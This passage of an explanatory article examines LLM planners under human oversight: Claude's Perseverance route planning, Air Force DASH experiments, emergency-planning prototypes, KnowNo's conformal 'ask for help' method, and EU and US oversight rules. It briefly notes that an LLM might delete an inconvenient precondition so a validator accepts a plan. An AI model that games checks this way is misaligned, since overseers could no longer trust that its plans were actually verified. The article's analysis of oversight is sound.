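In one of the changes, the engineers divided the route more finely in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. They had images from the rover's own cameras that Claude hadn't seen, and these showed the ripples more clearly.

The simulation predicted the rover's positions, looked for hazards along the way and tested whether the commands would work with the rover's software. Its half a million variables are mainly a measure of how much of the rover it covered. A simulation can detect a sand ripple only if its map of the terrain includes the ripple. The engineers' review was valuable because their images were a separate source of information, as was the volunteer's view of the flooded bridge.

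The published accounts disagree about how much people contributed. JPL says the route was planned "without the input of human route planners" and that the AI used the same images and data as they do. Anthropic says that engineers made minor changes and that Claude lacked the ground-level images. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* adds that the rover's human drivers chose the first part of the route on 10 December, using images from the rover. JPL may mean only that nobody helped Claude choose its waypoints. Its statement about the images is harder to reconcile with the other two accounts, unless it refers only to images from orbit. Claude proposed most of the route, and people planned the start of one drive and revised the rest where needed.

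NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows that the rover's self-driving software also compared paths from moment to moment on 10 December and could choose only those inside permitted zones. This software can steer around a rock that the route planner missed. The successful drives are therefore evidence for the whole arrangement, including the engineers and the self-driving software, but they don't show that Claude's waypoints would have been safe without the other checks.

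Such driving was already routine. In *Roving on the Edge*, Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that the rover drove 31.9 of its 42.3 kilometers, or about 75%, in its standard autonomous mode, although they also put the autonomous share of all driving at over 90%. In the standard mode, the rover avoids hazards it detects and zones that people have marked off-limits. Waypoint planning was still a human job, and Claude took over most of it for these two drives.

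People who plan routes also misjudge terrain. When Perseverance climbed out of Jezero Crater in 2024, the team expected one hillside to be easy because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil turned out to be much looser, the wheels slipped, and many drives stopped early. Loose and firm soil can look alike, so a better image might not have helped, and another reviewer with the same images could easily have made the same mistake.

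### Did Claude save time?

The JPL engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time, but neither JPL nor Anthropic reports measured planning times for the two drives. Anthropic makes Claude, so it has an interest in a good result.

Whether the estimate is right depends partly on how long checking takes. If a person spends an hour drawing a route and an hour checking it, having Claude draw it instantly would halve the total only if checking still took an hour. Checking could take longer, because the reviewer would no longer know why each waypoint was put where it is. MAPGEN users had this difficulty with plans they hadn't built themselves.

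JPL would welcome any saving. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the team that operates the rover's driving, arm and sampling systems between September 2024 and December 2025, reducing its size by 53.2%. Because of budget cuts, JPL replaced only 40% of the staff it had lost.

Two successful drives are too few to show how reliable the method is. A method that failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row one time in four. Together the drives covered 456 meters, about 1% of the distance Perseverance had traveled by then. Their length wasn't exceptional, since Perseverance had driven more than 219 meters on each of 37 sols by August 2025.

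Perseverance drove roughly another 3 kilometers before it broke the off-world distance record on 11 October 2026 (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven*, 2026). But neither NASA nor JPL appears to have announced any more drives with routes planned by an LLM. In August, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) still described AI route planning as something NASA was testing.

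### The Air Force's planning sprints

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams built tools that proposed courses of action, and the Air Force compared their results with those of military personnel. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the following results for DASH-1 and DASH-2, while those for DASH-3 come from the Air Force's own account by Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*:

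| Experiment | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Planning about seven times as fast with AI | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2 | Ten plans in about 8 seconds, compared with three in 16 minutes for people | Some of the tools' plans not viable |
| DASH-3 | Under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people | 97% viable for the best tool, compared with 48% for people |

The tasks changed and the 97% comes from one tool, so the rows don't show steady progress. The DASH-1 figures come from a brief Air Force claim, so the later experiments are more informative.

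### DASH-2: hundreds of plans to check

In DASH-2, the tools had to choose weapons for a given set of targets. Breaking Defense calculates that the tools produced plans 400 times as fast as the human staff. But some of the plans wouldn't have worked because of subtle errors, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools. A general on the project expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

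The Air Force's account is more positive. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley writes that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if the human staff also produced some plans that wouldn't have worked.

Henley also reports that a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At least two thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations therefore had a common cause. Asking the tool for more options would mostly have repeated the mistake, while fixing the algorithm would have removed it from every later plan. A person who notices such a pattern can help more by reporting it to the developers than by rejecting the plans one at a time.

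The tools also produce plans faster than people can check them. If a person needs two minutes to check a plan, ten plans take 20 minutes, which is longer than the human staff took to write three. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At two minutes each, checking 300 solutions would take ten hours. A validator could remove those that break a rule in its model, but if the model doesn't connect sensors with weather, the validator will pass the subtle errors too.

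The final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools, but the results Henley reports don't include how many faulty plans people caught or how long they spent looking for them. Without these figures, we can't tell how much of the 400-fold advantage would remain once someone had chosen a safe plan.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

The DASH-3 experiment took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, with personnel from the US, Canada and the UK. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled navy ship. The best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the people. But the conditions favored the tools in several ways, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* explains.

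The organizers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, electronic warfare and other areas. One participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Because real performance data is classified, the experiment used unclassified substitutes, which the participants hadn't worked with before.

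People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of it. But the company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. In a symbolic planning system, this would be part of writing the formal problem. The 97% therefore reflects people's careful preparation as well as the tool's ability to plan, and a comparison of planning times should include preparation time.

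The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools. If seven equally good tools each had an 80% chance of producing a viable plan, and each produced 20 plans, the highest score would average about 91% through luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 97% and 48%. But a commander who has to choose a tool before seeing the results would also want to know the average score, which the Air Force hasn't published.

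The DASH-3 simulation couldn't include weather properly, so weather was missing from much of the test and people announced events such as airfield closures by hand. In DASH-2, the example of a subtle error was choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. DASH-3 gave the tools few chances to make such errors, so the 97% doesn't show whether they had learned to avoid them.

We can't learn much about LLMs in particular from this result, because the Air Force didn't identify the companies or the methods behind their tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, warned that LLMs may misunderstand military jargon, so some of the tools may have included one. But a conventional optimization program could also take under a minute to produce routes that account for fuel, timing and risk. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), which is encouraging but hard to interpret without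 knowing how many tools used an LLM.

Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for turning a problem into a plan that units can carry out. If all 13 steps took equally long, cutting the time for one of them by 90% would shorten the whole process by about 7%. The real saving would depend on how much of the total time that step takes. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

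Participants found the tools helpful. One lieutenant, who had been skeptical, described some results as "about 80% solutions" and a good basis for further work. Participants' trust in the tools grew during the experiment. That would be reasonable with the best tool, but with one that was right only 70% of the time, it could mean more automation bias. The published results don't compare the tools' own plans with the plans that people finished with their help, which would be the most useful comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, so we can't assume that editing raised the 97%.

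### Emergency planning: prototypes so far

The published LLM planners for emergencies are prototypes. In *DisasterResponseGPT* (2023), a user describes the disaster, the objectives, the available resources and the main problems. The LLM, whose prompt includes guidance from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, then suggests several plans, and the user asks for changes until one is acceptable. The paper reports that the plans were similar in quality to those people wrote, but comparing written plans doesn't show whether they would have worked in a disaster.

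Only the user checks the plan in this arrangement. An experienced dispatcher might see that a suggested route crosses a flooded bridge. But the system doesn't step through the plan and add up the fuel, so the dispatcher would have to do that too.

*EpiPlanAgent* (2025) uses LLM agents to draft epidemic response plans. It gives them medical knowledge and national standards, and automatically checks the drafts for consistency. Such a check can detect that a plan lacks a required section or contradicts the official guidelines, but it can't verify that the local hospital has the beds the plan relies on unless somebody connects it to current hospital records.

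Both systems produce documents for people to read, so VAL couldn't check their plans unless they were first translated into PDDL. The MIT framework for first responders does use a formal model, but its developers haven't published any measurements of how well people plan with it. Results from emergency services' field tests of LLM planners are hard to find.

The successes on Mars would be hard to repeat in a flood. JPL had years of driving data, a simulation that it used every day and engineers with a second set of images. An ambulance service may have none of these. JPL also had hours to review a route over terrain that didn't change. A dispatcher may have two minutes, and the river can cover a road after the route is checked but before the ambulance gets there.

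An ambulance service could still test a planning tool safely. Dispatchers would plan as usual while the tool planned the same trips without sending anything to the crews. Experts could later judge both sets of plans against records of which roads were open, without knowing which set came from the tool.

The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose 5% of the dispatchers' plans are faulty and 3% of the tool's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the service would need roughly

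$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.03 \times 0.97\,]}{(0.05 - 0.03)^2} \approx 1{,}500$$

trips. At 20 trips a day, that would take 75 days. Most of those days would be dry, though, and a three-day flood would provide only 60 trips. Good results from an ordinary summer wouldn't show how the tool performs when roads are closing, so the service would also need exercises that simulate a flood.

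## When should the machine ask a person, and who has the final say?

A dispatcher with two minutes for each plan can't answer many questions, so a planning system has to choose its questions carefully. It will act on its own mistakes if it asks too rarely, but if it asks about every step, the dispatcher will tire and start approving whatever appears, as many of Anthropic's testers did.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let $p$ be the chance that the machine's preferred option is right, $h$ the chance that the person's answer is right, $L$ the loss from a mistake and $c$ the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

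$$(h - p)\,L > c$$

Suppose the dispatcher types "bring the weaker patient in first", and there is a 55% chance that this means patient 1. Asking which patient is meant takes two minutes, and the dispatcher would answer correctly 95% of the time. Fetching the wrong patient first wastes an hour. Asking therefore saves 0.40 × 60 = 24 minutes on average, or 22 after subtracting the time the question takes. If the machine were right 97% of the time without asking, a question would make the result slightly worse even before counting the delay.

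As a machine asks a person more questions, the answers get worse and each interruption becomes more disruptive, so a question that would be worth asking by itself may not be worth asking if the person has already answered many that day.

Usually, $p$ is the hardest of these numbers to find. An LLM can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so a system can't simply put the LLM's confidence into the formula.

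### Keeping every plausible option

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) proposed KnowNo as a way around this problem. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one.

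An LLM proposes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The LLM then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probabilities it gives to the five letters serve as scores. Scoring the letters instead of the steps' full text avoids the bias from comparing sentences of different lengths.

To interpret the scores, the program needs a *calibration set*, a collection of $N$ past situations in which people have marked the right option. For each one it calculates

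$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i}$$

where $\hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability that the LLM gave to the right option $y_i$ in situation $x_i$. A high $\kappa_i$ means that the LLM gave the right option little probability. The user chooses an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$. The program sorts the values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, called $\hat{q}$. In a new situation, it keeps every option with a score of at least $1 - \hat{q}$. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

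A very small calibration set is enough to show how this works. Suppose an ambulance service has 19 past requests and accepts an error rate of 10%. The position is $\lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$. If the 18th value is 0.70, the threshold for keeping an option is 0.30. Now the request about the weaker patient comes in, and the LLM gives these scores:

| Option | Score | At least 0.30? |
|---|---|---|
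| Fetch patient 1 first | 0.55 | Yes |
| Fetch patient 2 first | 0.35 | Yes |
| An option not listed here | 0.10 | No |

Two options remain, so the system asks the dispatcher which patient to fetch. With a threshold of 0.40, only patient 1 would have remained, and the system would have sent the ambulance without asking.

The guarantee is that the set $C(x)$ of remaining options contains the right one with probability

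$$P(y \in C(x)) \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

The example shows why. If the new request comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its $\kappa$ is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the right option passes the threshold.

This does not require a good LLM, but a worse one leaves more options in the set and so asks for help more often. In a test with kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5 favored the letters D and E regardless of what they stood for. It still met the target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

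A calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the threshold so the guarantee would hold for 99% of calibration sets of that size. People needed 1.5 hours to label the examples for tasks with one decision and about four hours for tasks with several.

Each step in a multi-step plan adds another chance of a mistake, so KnowNo scores each calibration plan by the lowest probability that the LLM gave to any of its correct steps. The guarantee then applies to the whole plan.

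### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the calibration set. An ambulance service that labels 400 requests from dry days has no guarantee for a flood. Ren and colleagues also assume that the LLM's text input describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action and that the person answers correctly. In the kitchen test, success could have fallen by up to 7 percentage points if the person had answered one question in ten wrongly.

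The guarantee is also an average over all tasks, including those where the robot asked. KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of the kitchen tasks. If all the failures had been among the 33% of tasks where it didn't ask, about 39% of its unaided choices would have been wrong. The real share is probably lower, but the guarantee doesn't rule out 39%, so a dispatcher can't assume that the robot is right 87% of the time when it doesn't ask.

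The method also counts every error the same, whether it is fetching the wrong patient or choosing the wrong parking bay. A service could set a stricter error rate for questions about patients, but a rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration examples. With fewer, the method can't exclude any option, so the machine always asks a person.

### Results from 2023 and later work

In simulated tests with a target of 85%, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 62% of tasks without help and 87% with help. A simpler rule, which added options until their combined probability passed a cutoff, did as well but needed help in 81% of tasks, compared with 67% for KnowNo.

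These robots still asked for help often. When one of them sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, help raised the share of correct plans from 41% to 76%. But the robot asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials, so someone would have had to stand by nearly all the time. The LLMs were PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, and current models would probably need much less help with such tasks.

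Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) attributes the high rates partly to training that ignores uncertainty, with conformal prediction applied only afterwards. Its method trains the LLM to produce smaller sets while keeping the guarantee, and it reports significantly fewer questions than the methods it was compared with. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a model that uses images and text to check a robot's possible actions. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applies such guarantees to translating instructions into temporal logic, the kind of step where a system could reverse "patient 1 first".

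### When the parties are stuck

Conformal prediction helps when several options look plausible. It doesn't help when the person, the validator and the planner can't agree on any plan.

Suppose the dispatcher wants to bring both patients back in one trip because both can sit up, and VAL rejects the plan at the second `load`. Who can resolve this depends on the reason for the limit. If the vehicle has only one place, the dispatcher has to give up the plan. If "room for one patient" meant one stretcher, the model is wrong, and whoever maintains it can correct it once the crew confirms the error. If the limit is a safety rule, only someone responsible for the rule should waive it.

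In the last two cases, changing the model and running VAL again is better than sending out the rejected plan. VAL stopped at the second `load`, so nobody has checked the steps after it. An LLM can draft the change but shouldn't approve it, because deleting an inconvenient precondition is often the easiest way to get a plan accepted.

When a complete planner proves that no plan exists, as with the flooded bridge, somebody has to correct the model or change the goal. An LLM can suggest changes and the planner can test each one. But leaving a patient at the clinic is a medical decision, and a dispatcher may not have the authority to make it. The service should decide who has that authority before the flood, since that person may be hard to reach during it.

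If time runs out before the search ends, the planner has neither found a plan nor shown that none exists. The screen must not display this as "no plan exists", or the dispatcher may give up on a patient the ambulance could have reached. The dispatcher can allow more time, ask for a simpler plan, or have an LLM propose one for VAL to check. Nobody needs to waive a rule or drop a goal yet.

### Plans for when there is no time

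An *anytime* planner reduces the risk of ending up with nothing. It returns a usable plan early and keeps improving it until somebody stops the search. LAMA works this way. One common technique is a variant of A\* that ranks each state $s$ by

$$f(s) = g(s) + w\,h(s)$$

where $g$ is the cost so far, $h$ is the estimated remaining cost and $w$ is a weight of at least 1. A large weight pushes the search towards states that look close to the goal, so it often finds a plan quickly. If $h$ never exceeds the true remaining cost, that plan costs at most $w$ times the optimum. The planner can then repeat the search with smaller weights. LAMA also lowers the weight as it goes, but its estimates can be too high, so its plans don't come with this limit.

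The dispatcher still has to decide when to stop the search. Suppose a planner finds a 50-minute plan after five seconds, a 44-minute plan after one minute and a 42-minute plan after ten minutes. Including the search time, the last patient arrives after about 50, 45 or 52 minutes, so it is best to stop after one minute. Nobody knows these figures in advance, but exercises can show when further searching usually starts to take more time than it saves.

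A crew can sometimes start before the search ends. Both eight-action ambulance plans begin with a drive over the bridge, so the ambulance can leave while the dispatcher decides which patient goes first.

People can also approve fallback plans in advance, such as "If the bridge closes while the ambulance is at the clinic, return by the ridge." This works on the first trip, because the ambulance reaches the clinic with 3 units of fuel and the ridge route uses 2. On the second trip it arrives with only 1 unit and can't get back that way. Covering both trips would take 5 units at the start, one more than the tank holds. Because the fallback is planned in advance, the dispatcher knows before anyone leaves that the ambulance would have no way back from the second trip if the bridge closed, and can decide whether to take that risk.

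A fallback can go out of date, so the system should run VAL on it again from the current state just before using it. Questions to the dispatcher need a fallback too. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that a person answers, but in a flood there may be nobody watching the screen. The service could decide beforehand that an ambulance at the hospital stays there if no answer arrives within two minutes.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

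In Europe, part of this will become a legal duty. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider builds oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer, the organization that uses it. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

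The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state". Stopping immediately could be the most dangerous option for an ambulance, so somebody has to work out a safe state for each point in the plan.

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias. This applies especially when the system gives people recommendations to act on, as an ambulance planner does when it proposes trips to a dispatcher.

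The Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or prioritize emergency calls. A planner that decides which patient gets the ambulance would normally count as high-risk. A tool that only turns a finished plan into readable English might qualify for the Act's exception for narrow procedural tasks. A planner without an LLM might still be subject to the duty, because the Act's recitals also count logic-based systems as AI.

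The duty doesn't apply yet. According to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it starts on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, which covers dispatch, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product safety laws.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A European air force could use planning tools like those in the DASH experiments without meeting Article 14. If a civilian ambulance service adopted the same software, the exclusion would no longer cover it.

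### US policy on the use of force

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a 2018 government white paper called "appropriate" a flexible term and said no fixed level of judgment suits every case.

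Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within limits that match its commander's and operator's intentions, such as a time or an area, must break off or get further input from the operator. KnowNo instead asks when several options look plausible. A weapon following the directive could misidentify a target, stay within its time and area limits, and never ask.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review, including those that protect staffed bases and vehicles, under an operator's supervision, against attacks that come too fast or in great numbers. These supervised systems may target only objects such as incoming missiles, not people.

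The directive covers only weapon systems. It probably doesn't apply to a program that suggests courses of action to a commander, as the DASH tools did, unless the program is part of a weapon.

The directive's 2023 wording may no longer be in force. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive, and that period ended by late September.

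NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from the same month, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, but warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

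Outsiders can't easily tell how closely the military follows its own AI guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The principles come from a memo and aren't binding, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

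### Does a reviewer without time or information count?

A dispatcher who has two minutes to review a very long plan can press a stop button but can't interpret the plan. On a plain reading of Article 14, that isn't effective oversight, because the article requires more than the ability to override the output. But it sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Its requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a brief look is enough.

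Responsibility is also divided between providers and deployers, in a way that Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe as asymmetric in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. The provider of a dispatch system could supply a clear display and a warning about overreliance, and the ambulance service could still give each dispatcher too many plans to read. Article 26 does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A dispatcher who never has time to read a plan arguably lacks that support.

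Explaining a rule to people may not be enough to stop them from trusting a plan that breaks it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, many participants trusted the currency plan even though a tutorial had explained the rule it broke.

Much therefore depends on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether staff have been trained. Anthropic's testers could refuse dangerous commands, which would count in the system's favor on a checklist, but most of them didn't refuse. Dispatch seems to need at least one measured test with planted errors, because a checklist can't show whether a dispatcher reads the plans or approves them all without reading them.

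The US directive is less demanding about individual decisions, but it requires the interface to help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets. An operator who sees only a target number and an approve button isn't making an informed decision, even if they formally have the final say.

When there is no time to review each decision, people can test the system, set its limits and approve fallback plans beforehand. JPL did this with Perseverance's scheduler, since nobody on Earth could approve each revision. This wouldn't be enough for a high-risk system in Europe, because Article 14 requires effective oversight while the system is in use. A dispatch service would still need somebody on duty with current road reports, time to read them and the authority to call an ambulance back.
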